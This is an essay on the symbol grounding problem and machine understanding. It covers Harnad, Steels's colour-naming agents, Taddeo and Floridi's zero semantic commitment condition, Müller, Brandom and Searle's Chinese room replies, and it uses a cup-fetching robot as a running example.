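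An obvious objection to grounding words in perception is that many words don't seem to pick out anything perceptible. Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method for deciding which things it applies to, such as a classifier that works on sensor data. He says that words like "serendipity" and "holy water" will never be grounded through perceptual processes, and sets them aside. Harnad had already considered a similar objection in 1996, that all games, or all things that are good or true, seem to have nothing in common that the senses could detect.

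Harnad gave two replies. First, if people can reliably sort things by perceiving them, then what they perceive must contain some basis for the sorting, even if it is a complicated mixture of alternatives, because otherwise their success would be inexplicable. Second, people can learn what a word means from its definition, even when they cannot perceive the thing it describes. His example was the "peekaboo unicorn", a horse with one horn that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone tries to observe it with their senses or an instrument. Nobody could perceive one, but we understand the phrase because we understand "horse", "horn", "vanish" and the other words in its definition.

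This reply works very well for "prime number". A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that only 1 and itself divide exactly. Someone who can count can test this with pebbles. Six pebbles make two equal rows of three, so six isn't prime. Seven pebbles only make equal rows if they form a single row or each row has one pebble, so seven is prime. The definition gives the learner a procedure that can, in principle, settle every case without a prime-number detector. "Serendipity" also seems manageable. If it means finding something good by chance while looking for something else, the learner needs to recognise searching, finding and luck, which takes some insight into what other people want.

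"Holy water" is water that a priest has blessed. It can look, taste and test like ordinary water, so a classifier that examines only the water can't tell the two apart. They differ in their history, as Anna's cup and its twin do. A learner who watched the blessing could know which glass was which. But an actor who says the same words on stage doesn't make holy water, so the learner also has to know who counts as a priest. That depends on whom a church recognises, so applying the term requires knowing facts about people and institutions. Someone could learn these facts by taking part in the community's life, but this is very different from learning to recognise mushrooms.

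A person can memorise that quarks are the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and even learn the definitions of "proton" and "neutron", without having any idea which measurements would count as evidence of a quark. Physicists do know which measurements would count, through their theories and instruments. This difference exposes a tension in Harnad's account. In 1996 he wrote that a robot's symbol is grounded if the robot can pick out which category of sensory patterns the symbol refers to. The peekaboo unicorn produces no sensory patterns, so its name can't pass that test directly. If we call the name grounded anyway because its definition uses grounded words, then "quark" seems to be grounded too for someone who has only memorised its definition. We would no longer have a practical way to distinguish that person from a physicist.

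"Justice" is the hardest of the five. We might define it as giving people what they deserve, but deserving something roughly means having a just claim to it, so the definition is circular and the learner needs examples. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people could learn "goodness" this way, by having others point out what is good and what isn't. But while a poisonous toadstool makes people sick whatever their neighbours think of it, a child who calls a punishment unfair gets feedback only from other people, who may disagree. Such examples can teach the child how a particular group uses the word, but they may not teach what justice is, if it is more than that.

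The learner also has to combine the parts of a definition correctly. A horse behind a striped fence would set off both a horse detector and a stripe detector, but it isn't a zebra. The learner has to understand that the stripes belong on the horse's coat. Harnad noted that his system would need some logical words, such as "not" and "all", as well as grounded names, but he didn't explain how a learner would acquire them. The review article *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem* says that the part of the problem that most needs research is the step from symbols tied to particular things to relations among symbols.

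Harnad's reply defeats the simplest form of the objection. Abstract words don't each need a detector, so a theory of grounding shouldn't be rejected for failing to supply one for each. But the reply assumes that the learner can combine words properly, and it works best where a definition settles which cases count. With "justice" and "holy water", the learner relies heavily on other people's corrections to learn what the words apply to.

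### From one cup to cups in general

Object anchoring let the robot keep track of one cup, while category grounding lets it recognise cups it has never encountered and learn a new word, such as "mug", from a description. A system with category grounding can also learn "red" from experience, so it no longer needs the programmer's table of hues that anchoring relied on. But category grounding can't replace anchoring, because recognising cups doesn't help the robot tell Anna's cup from an identical one.

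Neither ability shows that the robot understands the word "cup". Each forager in the mushroom simulation learned by trial and error which mushrooms to eat, using a network of just 21 units, and few people would say that it understood the call EAT. One could reply that the foragers knew only a handful of categories and that understanding might come with a much wider range of abilities. Harnad took that possibility seriously for a robot that could pass his T3 test, which requires matching everything people can do with words and things. But in *On the Virtues of Theft Over Honest Toil*, he described his account as a theory of symbol grounding, not of meaning. He argued that a thought means something only if it is grounded and there is also something it feels like to think it.

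## Whether designers and teachers supply the meaning

A programmer set the limits of "small" for the kitchen robot, and Cangelosi and Harnad decided which mushrooms went with the call EAT. Someone might object that these links contain only their makers' meanings, because the makers put their own understanding of "small" or EAT into a rule or a training signal and the machine carries it out. If so, the symbols still have only derived meaning, even if the machine runs for years without anyone reading its output.

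### Shakey and the taught robot

Steels believes that the symbol grounding problem has been solved, but he accepts much of this objection. His example is Shakey, a mobile robot from the early 1970s that could carry out a command to go to the next room and approach the big pyramid in the corner. Shakey perceived its surroundings, built a model of them, used the model to interpret the sentence, and then planned and carried out its actions. Its word "pyramid" therefore had a working link to pyramids. But Nils Nilsson and Shakey's other designers had divided the robot's world into kinds of things, devised tests for "big" and "pyramid" that a program could run, and written the code that tied each word to its test. Steels concluded that the designers had supplied the semantics.

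Machine learning removes some of this manual work. In supervised learning, a person shows the system correct and incorrect uses of a word, and the system works out its own test for telling them apart. Steels was impressed by a robot that Deb Roy and his collaborators had taught this way, but he didn't think this approach could ever solve the problem either, because people had arranged the robot's world and chosen its examples, and its words came from a human language that already categorized things in a particular way.

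Steels therefore also required a robot to form its own categories, establish its own words for them, and have a task that makes some distinctions useful. He used "meaning" for a feature that matters to what an agent is doing. The colour of mushrooms is meaningful in this sense if it separates the poisonous ones from the rest, but a program that merely stores colours does not yet have meanings.

### The colour guessing game

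Steels and his students tested this idea with robots that play a guessing game. In one version, small humanoid robots walk up to a table of colour samples. They have cameras, a script for the game and a procedure for making categories, but they start with no colour categories or words.

Steels and Belpaeme (2005), in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, studied the game in detail using simulated agents. The agents' world consisted of 1,269 standard colour chips, whose reflected light had been recorded with a spectrometer. The program turned each chip into three numbers, for lightness, red versus green and yellow versus blue, so that every chip was a point in a three-dimensional space. A category was made of one or more units, each centred on a point in this space. A unit's response to a chip at distance d from its centre was

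response = exp(−d²/200)

A unit's response is 1 at its centre, 0.61 at a distance of 10, and practically zero at 50. The program added up the weighted responses of each category's units and assigned each chip to the category with the highest total.

A game has two players, a speaker and a hearer:

1. Both see the same four chips, say an orange, a green, a blue and a grey one. The program picks one as the topic, here the orange chip, and only the speaker knows which it is.
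2. The speaker looks for a category that covers the topic and none of the other three chips. If it has none, the game fails, and the speaker creates a new category centred on the topic or extends an old one.
3. The speaker utters the word that it associates most strongly with the category. If it has no word, it invents one from random syllables, such as "wabado".
4. A hearer that doesn't know the word can't guess, so the game fails. The speaker points to the orange chip, and the hearer stores "wabado" with a category that singles out that chip, creating one if necessary.
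5. A hearer that knows the word applies its own category for it and points to the chip that fits best.
6. If this is the topic, the game succeeds. If not, the speaker points to the right chip.

The agents then adjust their associations. The hearer's new link between "wabado" and its category starts with a strength of 0.5. If the next game with that word succeeds, the link's strength rises to 0.6, and the hearer's links between rival words and the same category each lose 0.1. If the game fails, the link loses 0.1. Success also strengthens the category, while unused categories slowly fade. Successful words are therefore used more often, which gives them more chances to succeed, and the agents' categories gradually become more alike.

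Ten agents that only practised telling chips apart, without communicating, succeeded almost 100% of the time after 1,000 games, compared with about 26% for categories created at random. In the guessing game, the hearer's success rate rose to 90%, where random pointing would have given about 25%. It didn't reach 100% because some colours fall between two categories, and two agents can disagree about them, as people do. Steels later presented a run with 20 agents and described their success as "almost total".

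Steels and Belpaeme also compared the categories of five populations that had started with the same settings and differed only in their random choices. On their scale, zero means that the agents' categories are identical:

| Condition | Difference within a population | Difference between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents practise without communicating | 9.2 to 9.8 | 10.1 to 11.3 |
| Agents play the guessing game | 0.3 to 0.6 | 3.8 to 6.1 |

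The scale also depends on how many categories the agents have, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. The second row is a partial answer to the objection that the meanings come from the agents' makers. Agents with the same program and the same colour chips agreed closely with their own group but not with other groups. Steels and Belpaeme had therefore not fixed in advance which colours "wabado" would cover, and could find out only by examining the agents.

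The researchers still supplied a lot. They wrote the script and the learning rules, gave every simulated agent the same colour perception, and decided that singling out a chip was worth doing. Steels says that his team can control which categories the robots need by changing the samples. If all the samples are shades of blue, for example, the robots develop very fine distinctions among blues. He complains that in supervised learning a human sets up the robot's world, and his team's control over the samples is uncomfortably similar. But nobody told his agents which chips belonged together or what to call them.

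Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, thought that the colour game left out the most important thing. He argued that picking out one of four visible colours is a relative judgement, whereas categorising means judging what kind of thing something is when it appears on its own. Animals learn categories because mistakes have consequences, such as getting sick from eating the wrong mushroom. In the colour game, guessing correctly matters only because the researchers decided that it does. This seems right, but it applies equally to the mushroom simulation, because the simulated foragers never got sick either.

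### The zero semantic commitment condition

Taddeo and Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned the demand for autonomy into a formal requirement, the zero semantic commitment condition. It has three clauses:

- (a) The system may not start with any semantic resources already installed.
- (b) Nobody who already has meanings may upload semantic resources from outside.
- (c) The system may have capacities and resources of its own, such as sensors, motors and learning algorithms, as long as these aren't semantic.

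Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals from the preceding fifteen years and concluded that all of them failed. They objected that if the neural network in Harnad's proposal learns "quadruped animal" from examples and corrections, the person who chooses the examples and makes the corrections has supplied the category. A network can also look for groups in its data without corrections, but they replied that its designer must build in biases that affect which groups it finds, and someone must check whether those groups make sense. They raised the same objection to a simulation by Cangelosi, Harnad and a colleague in which a network learned to name circles, squares and other shapes, because its trainers already knew the names.

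Another of the eight was CLARION, Ron Sun's system that learns by trial and error which actions lead to its goal. It receives a reward for good choices and a punishment for bad ones. Taddeo and Floridi objected that the programmer sets the goal, the rewards and the punishments. Sun had suggested that such systems might acquire their initial directedness through simulated evolution. Taddeo and Floridi answered that the programmer would still choose the environment and the formula that determines which systems survive.

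They objected that each proposal presupposed some of the meaning whose origin it was supposed to explain, though they didn't deny that these systems could work. The objection depends on what counts as a semantic resource, and they gave no independent test for this. For example, a reward signal is only a number, so one could list it under clause (c), with the sensors and learning algorithms, as easily as under clause (b).

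### Meanings from actions

Taddeo and Floridi then proposed their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which a symbol's first meaning is an internal state that an action produces in the system. They illustrated this with an imaginary robot called FOTOC that moves around a laboratory and has light sensors on its sides.

FOTOC consists of two connected machines. The first moves and senses, and each kind of action or perception puts it into a particular internal state. Turning left by 15 or 30 degrees may produce the same state if the machine is too coarse to register the difference. The second machine reads these states even more coarsely, so it may treat left and right turns alike. When it receives a state that it hasn't recorded before, it pairs the state with an unused symbol from its stock and stores the pair. It then produces the same symbol whenever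 a similar state arrives. If e is FOTOC's interaction with its environment, f(e) is the resulting state of the first machine, and the symbol is g(f(e)). An observer might translate this symbol as "turning".

In this first step, FOTOC's symbol gets its meaning from the turn itself, whether the robot turned to avoid a wall or at random. Taddeo and Floridi called this process "teleologically free" (free of purposes) and concluded that it didn't breach their condition.

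They still had to explain how the robot would come to use its symbols consistently. For this they appealed to Hebb's rule, a principle from neuroscience that connections often active together grow stronger. A pairing that happened to occur more often than others would become increasingly stable. They also imagined many such robots evolving in an environment where those that formed stable pairings gained more energy. The robots could later develop a shared vocabulary through a guessing game like Steels's, in which those that reacted correctly to a warning about a predator would be more likely to survive. In their view, the symbols would have meanings before this communication began.

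Taddeo and Floridi's appeal to evolution is open to the same objection they had raised against Sun. They say that the environment rewards stable pairings and that no programmer needs to intervene, but in a simulation somebody has to write an environment that rewards them. If a programmer's survival formula was a semantic commitment in Sun's case, it is hard to see why a programmer's distribution of energy isn't one here.

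FOTOC's symbols also can't be wrong. Suppose a faulty sensor puts the first machine into its "dark" state in a brightly lit room, and the second machine produces the matching symbol. If the symbol means the internal state, it is correct because the robot is in that state, even though we would want to call it a mistake. A symbol that can't misrepresent anything gives the robot no information about the room. It is also unclear how the symbols help FOTOC before it has other robots to communicate with. The robot turns and then labels the turn, and Taddeo and Floridi describe no task that it performs better because of the label. The relation between symbols and states is so loose that almost any device that tags its own states consistently would seem to have grounded symbols.

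### Müller's dilemma about goals

Müller argues that the condition itself is the problem. A meaningful symbol can be used rightly or wrongly, but nothing can be right or wrong for a system that isn't trying to do anything. If FOTOC has no goals, none of its pairings is better than any other, and it is no more a user of symbols than a sunflower that turns towards the sun. If it does have goals, they were either there from the start or came from outside, and Taddeo and Floridi had rejected other proposals for this same reason.

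He puts the same question to Steels. The colour game does have a standard of success, but he asks for whom it counts as success. The programmers, not the agents, chose the game, defined its aim and picked settings that would achieve it. The agents do use the outcome, since each failure changes their associations, so they are better off than FOTOC in this respect.

Müller's own view of goals suggests a way out of the dilemma. He says that goals are necessary but not sufficient for meaning, and that plants and single-celled organisms have goals without meanings. So a designer who gives a robot a goal hasn't thereby given it a meaning. For instance, a robot that has to keep its battery charged has a reason to distinguish charging stations from other objects, even if its designer hasn't told it what a charging station looks like. If clause (c) permits goals of this kind, the condition becomes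 possible to meet, but also much less strict. Taddeo and Floridi could then no longer dismiss CLARION just because its programmer had chosen the rewards.

### Would people pass?

A child learning the word "cup" has trouble meeting clause (b), because adults who already know the word's meaning hold up cups, say the word and correct the child's mistakes. Clause (a) is also hard to meet. Harnad pointed out in his reply to Steels and Belpaeme that human colour categories have a large inborn component, which evolution supplied.

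Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, made a related argument that if the mind is a digital computer, some meaning would have to be innate. If the mind computes with meaningful symbols, it needs them before it can start thinking, so it can't have acquired them by thinking. If its symbols are meaningless, it has no attention, interest or intention with which to attach them to anything. The word "gold" has causal connections to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks as well as to the metal, and it seems to take a speaker's intention to single out the metal. The second half of the argument is weaker. Steels's agents narrow down what "wabado" covers through failed games, without anything that we would ordinarily call an intention. The argument can't assume that the result isn't meaning, because that is the point in dispute.

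A defender of the condition could say that evolution gives children only eyes, curiosity and a capacity to learn, and that parents provide sounds and examples while the child does the rest. This is a reasonable description of childhood, but it fits Deb Roy's robot about equally well, since its designers gave it a camera and a learning procedure, and its teachers gave it sentences and situations. People fail the condition if we read it strictly, so failing it doesn't show that a symbol lacks meaning. Any reading lenient enough for people to pass also lets some trained machines pass.

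The condition makes more sense as a constraint on explaining how meaning first arose. The first creatures to use symbols can't have learned them from anyone who already had symbols, so an explanation that includes a teacher leaves out the hard part. Müller thinks the strict version goes too far even here, because the condition excludes innate semantic resources, and a species develops new abilities through inherited changes. How meaning first arose is also a separate question from whether a particular system has it now.

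Steels's team has more agents than robots, so it stores an agent's complete state after a game and loads another agent into the same body. Suppose an engineer loads a copy of an experienced agent into a new robot. The copy says "wabado" for the same colours as the original and corrects itself in the same way after a failure, but it formed none of its categories itself. If "wabado" means something in the original but not in the copy, then meaning depends on a system's history as well as on what it can do. Some philosophers hold that a history of learning or selection helps to fix what a state is about, though the copy might inherit the original's history. If the word has meaning in both, a system doesn't need to have worked out its own links between symbols and perception.

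Steels's agents formed the link between "wabado" and certain colours themselves, so it is hard to dismiss as their designers' meaning passed on. Shakey's designers, by contrast, had written the test for "pyramid" and could have said what the word covered before they switched the robot on. But the agents' autonomy doesn't show that they understand "wabado". Müller remarks that an interactive robot of this kind is still the purely rule-following device that Searle was attacking, and that a model of lactation doesn't produce milk. Searle could play the agents' game in his room by looking up triples of numbers, inventing syllables and adding or subtracting 0.1 according to the rules. He might play it well for years without finding out that the numbers stood for colours.

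## What understanding adds to a working link

If Searle can use "wabado" correctly without understanding it, then understanding takes more than correct use. Philosophers disagree about what else it takes, and about where the working link ends. Paul Schweizer, Müller and Harnad each divide the grounding problem in two, and their divisions look similar but differ when applied to the same case.

### Where Schweizer, Müller and Harnad draw the line

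Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, starts with a thermostat, in which a piece of metal responds to the temperature of the room and switches the heating on or off. We might say that the metal "represents" the temperature. On a weak reading, this is just a convenient way to describe a dependable correlation, and there is no fact about what the metal is really about for anyone to get wrong. On the strong reading, a state is about one thing rather than another, whether or not anyone finds it useful to describe it that way.

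Schweizer thinks that nothing in nature satisfies the strong reading, including human minds. A formal system always has more than one possible interpretation, so a program can't settle what its symbols are about. He argues that connecting the program to a camera doesn't help, because different objects can send it exactly the same signal. For example, someone could swap two identical objects without the observer noticing, as happened with cup-22. He also argues that a robot that could do everything humans can do would be a reason to doubt that we have any special property that makes our thoughts really about things, since engineers would have built it from computation and ordinary mechanisms without adding one. This reverses a familiar argument that such a robot's thoughts would really be about things because ours are.

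The swapped objects support Schweizer's view less than he suggests. They show that the robot's present state doesn't determine which cup that state is about, but the anchor's history still might. Schweizer answers that we have to explain behaviour by what is inside the system now. A duplicate of a trained neural network, like the copied colour-game agent, would behave just as the original does. This is a good reason to leave aboutness out of an explanation of what the robot does next, but a weaker reason to deny that there is any fact about which cup the name was for.

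Müller modelled his two problems on the philosopher David Chalmers's division of the problem of consciousness. Chalmers separated the problem of explaining what awareness does, such as telling things apart and reporting mental states, from the problem of explaining why experience accompanies these functions. Müller's easy problem likewise covers only behaviour and function, while his hard problem includes the experience of understanding. He accepts that his hard problem may be badly formed if the problem of consciousness is, and he recommends working on the easy one.

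For Harnad, grounding is the ability to pick out the things that words refer to and deal with them appropriately. In *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), he called this "easy" in principle, if not in practice, and said the hard part is explaining why organisms feel anything. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he wrote that meaning and understanding each have an easy side, which is doing things, and a hard side, which is felt. He told GPT-4, in a conversation with the model, that it had an astounding ability to do things with language but was ungrounded and felt nothing. So for Harnad a system can have much of the easy side without being grounded. He also reserves "meaning" for whole statements. The word "cat" has a referent, while "the cat is on the mat" has a meaning and can be true or false.

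A robot might do everything people do with words and things, for a lifetime, but feel nothing. Harnad would say that its words are grounded but that it means nothing by them. Müller would say that its makers had solved the easy problem without addressing the hard one. Schweizer would say that its states represent things in the weak sense, exactly as ours do. The lack of feeling wouldn't matter to him, because he thinks consciousness only explains why it *seems* to us that our thoughts are really about things.

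Suppose instead that somebody discovered an objective fact that made the thermostat's metal about the temperature. That would refute Schweizer but not Harnad, since the thermostat would presumably still feel nothing. The strong reading and the felt side of meaning are therefore separate, though Müller's hard problem includes both. According to the 2015 article *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized in artificial agents*, Harnad's definition concerned reference to physical things and wasn't meant to solve the problem of aboutness in general, which helps explain the mismatch.

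Schweizer's weak reading also differs from weak grounding. Whether a robot reliably brings cups is a matter of fact, and an engineer can be wrong about it. On the weak reading, the only optional part is calling the robot's internal state a representation.

### Four cases

There are at least five candidates for what understanding adds. It helps to try each of them on the same four cases:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room gets cold.
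- A robot reliably fetches cups, including cups it has never encountered.
- A trained parrot squawks "That's red" whenever it sees something red. As Wanderer, in *Parrots*, notes, the American philosopher Robert Brandom often introduces his views by asking how such a parrot differs from a person who makes the same noise.
- A driver tells a mechanic, "I think my alternator has gone." She picked up the word from a neighbour. She can't define it, and she couldn't find the alternator under the bonnet.

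| What understanding requires | Thermostat | Robot | Parrot | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content that can be mistaken | By its makers' standard | By its makers' standard, perhaps also its own | By the trainer's standard | Yes |
| Flexible use | No | Depends on the robot | No | Partly |
| Answerability to a community | No | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Something at stake | No | Very little | Yes | Yes |
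| Experience of meaning | Presumably not | Unknown | Doubtful | Yes |

### Content that can be mistaken

A belief that today is hot is false if today is cold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, this difference between correct and incorrect representation is arguably central to mental content. Müller relied on the same idea in his argument about goals. A state can be wrong only if there is a fact about what it represents, so this candidate requires that Schweizer's strong reading be true of something.

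If someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. We could say that the thermostat's metal strip is wrong about the room, or that it is right about the air around it. The people who installed it wanted a warm room, so by their standard it is wrong, but nothing in the metal itself makes one description more correct than the other.

Philosophers often discuss the same difficulty using a frog that catches flies but will also snap at an air-gun pellet. The frog is mistaken about the pellet if the state that triggers its tongue means "fly", but not if it means "fly or pellet". The problem of deciding between these meanings is called the disjunction problem. Teleological theories try to solve it by appealing to the state's biological function. For example, if the state evolved because it helped the frog's ancestors catch food, snapping at the pellet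 is an error. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, says that these theories explain error better than other naturalistic theories do, but they are controversial because they make what an organism thinks now depend on its history.

Schweizer considers the disjunction problem ill-posed because he thinks there is no fact about what the frog's state really means. Other philosophers are divided. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports that three people with ties to Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that such theories had failed, though the post's author had thought the theories were making important progress.

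The frog's snap can't settle the question, because flies and pellets both trigger it. We would need evidence about what the state evolved or was trained to detect, or signs that the system itself treats some results as errors. The robot might pick up a small red jar, find a lid on it, put it back and keep looking for a cup. It would then have corrected its own classification, which the thermostat never does. Schweizer, though, would see only more causes and effects. When the parrot says "That's red" to an orange, it has made a mistake by its trainer's standard and may not get a nut. The driver is simply wrong if her battery is flat and her alternator is fine.

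The ability to be wrong is probably necessary for understanding, but it isn't enough. A frog may mistake a pellet for food without understanding any words. FOTOC's symbols lacked even this ability, because they were correct whatever happened.

### Flexible use

Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, imagines a wand that lights up whenever someone points it at something "grivey". It lights up for doorknobs and cats, but not for microphones and dogs. With the wand, anyone could label things as grivey without ever making a mistake, and still have no idea what they had found out. Brandom's explanation, taken from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, is that nothing follows from something's being grivey. He compares this with coloured stickers on boxes in an attic, which are mere labels until we learn that red means "throw away", green means "keep"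 and yellow means "needs sorting".

The parrot is in the same position with "red". In Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, understanding a concept is a practical ability to tell what follows from applying it and what would imply that it applies. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". Nobody could have this ability with only one concept, because each concept gets its content partly from its relations to others.

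This makes understanding more demanding than category grounding. Brandom argues that learning labels, or being able to combine them, isn't enough to take a system beyond labelling. On his view, a system that uses "horse" and "stripes" to recognise zebras has only a compound label until it can draw conclusions from something's being a zebra, such as that it is an animal and will need water.

A test of understanding also has to look at the conclusions a system draws from an expression, as well as the circumstances in which it uses it. Brandom points out that "I will write a book about Hegel" and "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel" can be appropriate on the same occasions, but only the first implies that lightning won't strike the speaker dead this afternoon.

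We can test this kind of understanding by behaviour. An engineer could tell the robot that a cup is cracked and then ask for tea. She could also check whether it washes a cup or brings a mug when all the cups are dirty, and whether it can explain why it didn't bring a colander. Another test is to say, "If the blue cup is cracked, bring the red one." To follow this, the robot has to use "the blue cup is cracked" without concluding that the cup is cracked. Brandom treats this ability to use a claim inside a larger one as a further level of conceptual sophistication. If the engineer writes hundreds of such tests and keeps them secret until the robot is finished, the score is good evidence of how flexibly it uses "cup". The robot could still fail in an untested situation, as could a student who passes an exam.

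The thermostat has one response and can't draw further conclusions from it. A robot that only detects cups and picks them up does slightly better, because its label has a practical consequence. A robot that can also reason about cups might do well on the whole test. Brandom's parrot fails because he describes it that way, and only experiments could show how much a real parrot can do. The driver partly passes, because she knows that the alternator is part of her car, that a new tyre won't fix it and that she should ask a mechanic, but she can't say how a broken alternator would affect the battery. On this account understanding comes in degrees, which fits Searle's remark that he understood French stories less well than English ones.

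However, Searle could pass a written version of the test by following his rules. Anyone who agrees that he would still understand nothing must think that understanding requires something besides this ability.

### Answerability to a language community

Brandom himself thinks that making a claim involves more than skill at inference. If John says, "The traffic light is red," then in Brandom's view he has taken on a commitment. Others can ask what entitles him to it, point out that it conflicts with something else he said, or rely on it in their own reasoning. Unlike John, the parrot hasn't given testimony. We can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby, but only as we could from a photocell that responds to red light. Understanding John means knowing what he has committed himself to, what would entitle him to it and what is incompatible with it.

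Evidence for this kind of understanding would come from whether other people ask the speaker for reasons, and whether the speaker defends the claim or withdraws it when somebody shows that it is wrong.

The driver does very well here. If the mechanic tells her that the part she is pointing to is the starter motor, she accepts the correction, because by "alternator" she meant whatever mechanics call an alternator. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what a word in a public language refers to depends on the speaker's surroundings and community, as well as on what is in the speaker's head. Schweizer accepts this for public languages but denies that it gives the states in anyone's head content of their own. So the driver can talk about alternators without being able to recognise one. The previous two candidates left open what makes her word about alternators, and the answer depends largely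 on other people.

We don't ask a thermostat for its reasons, but the robot is harder to classify. If it tells Anna that her cup is in the dishwasher and she can't find it there, she might complain to the robot, and it might withdraw its claim and look again. But people would probably hold its owner or manufacturer responsible for any serious mistake. If a community could make robots responsible just by deciding to treat them that way, a robot could come to understand its words because people's habits changed, while nothing about the robot did. This doesn't sound like a symbol meaning something to the system itself. If the robot has to take on responsibility itself, we need to know what this involves apart from defending, withdrawing and keeping track of its claims. If it involves nothing else, we are again only testing for flexible use.

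### Something at stake

The parrot and the thermostat fail both of Brandom's tests. Brandom says that, for Sellars's purposes, the difference between a responding artefact and a sentient organism isn't essential. Enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity by which living things keep themselves going, disagree. Thompson (2011) describes living as "sense-making in precarious conditions". An organism's life is precarious because it will die unless it keeps doing things like finding food, so some features of the world are good or bad *for it*.

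Müller attributes a similar objection to Ezequiel Di Paolo and his colleagues, that robots lack the right functional architecture for meaning because they have no desires and no precarious life. Müller lists this among the answers to his easy problem. If he is right to do so, robots have nothing at stake because of how engineers build them, and engineers might be able to change that.

In *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition*, Hooijmans and Keijzer (2007) ask whether robots are agents at all, which they call the biological grounding problem. A six-legged robot may remind us of an insect, but the similarity could exist only for us. They say it is unclear which biological properties a robot would need. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) proposes three that engineers could build in and inspect: a body, taking part in language with others, and precariousness. According to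 the paper, robots that carry out tasks have only a body. Robots that hold conversations also take part in language but lack precariousness, and models of self-maintaining organisms have bodies and precariousness but no language.

We can test whether a system has anything at stake by checking whether it would stop existing if it acted badly and whether it adjusts its behaviour to prevent this. A thermostat in a freezing house meets neither condition. The cup-fetching robot may return to its charger when its battery runs low, but if it doesn't, someone can charge it a month later and it will carry on as before. People disagree about how much worse the consequences would have to be for the robot to have something at stake. An engineer could make a program delete itself when a stored number reached zero, but it isn't obvious that this would give the program a stake in anything.

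Having something at stake might be necessary for anything to mean something to a system, but it can't explain what a particular word means or why one person understands it better than another. The parrot has something at stake because it needs to eat, but what matters to it when it squawks "That's red" is the nut it gets afterwards. If the squawk means anything to the parrot, it may be closer to a request for a nut than to a claim about colour. The driver and the mechanic both have lives to look after, yet the mechanic understands "alternator" far better than the driver does.

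### The experience of meaning

Searle and Harnad both connect meaning with consciousness. According to Schweizer, Searle's later view was that our thoughts are really about things because we are conscious of what they are about. Harnad holds that there is a feeling of meaning a sentence such as "The cat is on the mat", and that a system without this feeling can at most do what people who mean the sentence do.

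We each seem to know directly whether we have this experience, but we have to judge whether others have it from their behaviour and their similarity to us. The parrot has a brain and sense organs, so it probably has experiences, though they need not include an experience of meaning "red". The driver presumably feels that she means something by "alternator". But if she had confused the alternator with the starter motor, her sentence might feel just as meaningful to her, so the feeling is a poor guide to how well she can use the word.

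Harnad thinks we can check for understanding in one special case. A program does the same thing on any hardware, so Searle can run it himself and tell us whether he understands. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". But Müller points out that Searle's failure to understand doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand. The method also doesn't work for a robot that uses sensors and motors, because Searle can carry out its program but can't become the rest of the machine.

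Harnad says that if a robot behaved just as we do, its abilities might or might not guarantee feeling, and we can't hope to find out which. He distinguishes this from the problem of explaining feeling. Even if an all-knowing deity told us that the robot felt something, we still wouldn't know how or why it did.

Suppose two robots pass all of the engineer's tests with cups, but only one of them has any experience. If understanding is flexible use, both understand "cup", and the tests are good evidence that they do. If it requires experience, only one does, and we could not find out which by testing their behaviour further.

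## Whether perception and action are enough for understanding, or needed for it

A program that only exchanges text has never had contact with cups, but the kitchen robot looks at them and picks them up. Perhaps Searle's room lacked this contact. Researchers at Yale suggested this to Searle, who called it the robot reply. They proposed that a computer would really understand if it controlled a robot that could do something very much like seeing, walking, hammering nails and eating.

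Perception and action could be enough for understanding without being needed for it, or needed without being enough. If they are enough, engineers could get from weak grounding to strong grounding by building better robots. If they are needed, nothing that lacks them can understand, however well it uses words.

### The robot reply and Searle's answer

Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot. In our kitchen, sheets of Chinese symbols would reach him through a slot. Some carry Anna's request for a cup and others come from the robot's camera, but nobody tells him that. He looks them up in his rulebook and hands out other symbols, as before. Some of these drive the motors, so the robot picks up the cup, and he doesn't know that either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

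1. Whatever the camera detects reaches the man as more symbols.
2. The man follows the program perfectly and understands none of the symbols.
3. If the man doesn't understand them, the robot doesn't either.
4. Therefore, adding a camera and motors to a program doesn't produce understanding.

Searle also pointed out that the robot reply is inconsistent with the claim he was attacking, that thinking is nothing but symbol manipulation, because it requires causal links to the world as well. This is a fair objection to people who think a program is enough, but it doesn't apply to those who think understanding requires both a program and a body.

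The first premise is questionable because raw camera data are not symbols in Harnad's sense unless somebody first replaces them with arbitrary codes. If the man shaded squares on graph paper according to the camera's brightness values, he would see a picture of a cup and might work out which Chinese character goes with it. He couldn't do this with a page of Chinese text, because the characters don't resemble what they stand for. However, he would recognise the picture only because he can see and already has experience of cups. The example shows that the data contain information about the cup, but not that processing them produces understanding.

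The second premise is hard to dispute, since Searle is describing himself. Most of the argument rests on the third.

### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply deny the third premise. They say the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

Searle asked his critics to imagine that the man memorises everything, does the calculations in his head and leaves the room. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some critics answered that he would contain two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two aren't remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one only knows which squiggle follows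 which.

This shows less than Searle thought. Suppose the man memorises a chess program in which numbers stand for moves. He could follow it to beat a grandmaster by post without knowing that chess exists. A process can therefore have an ability that the person carrying it out lacks. Searle would say that this process doesn't understand chess. He may be right, but the man's ignorance doesn't prove it.

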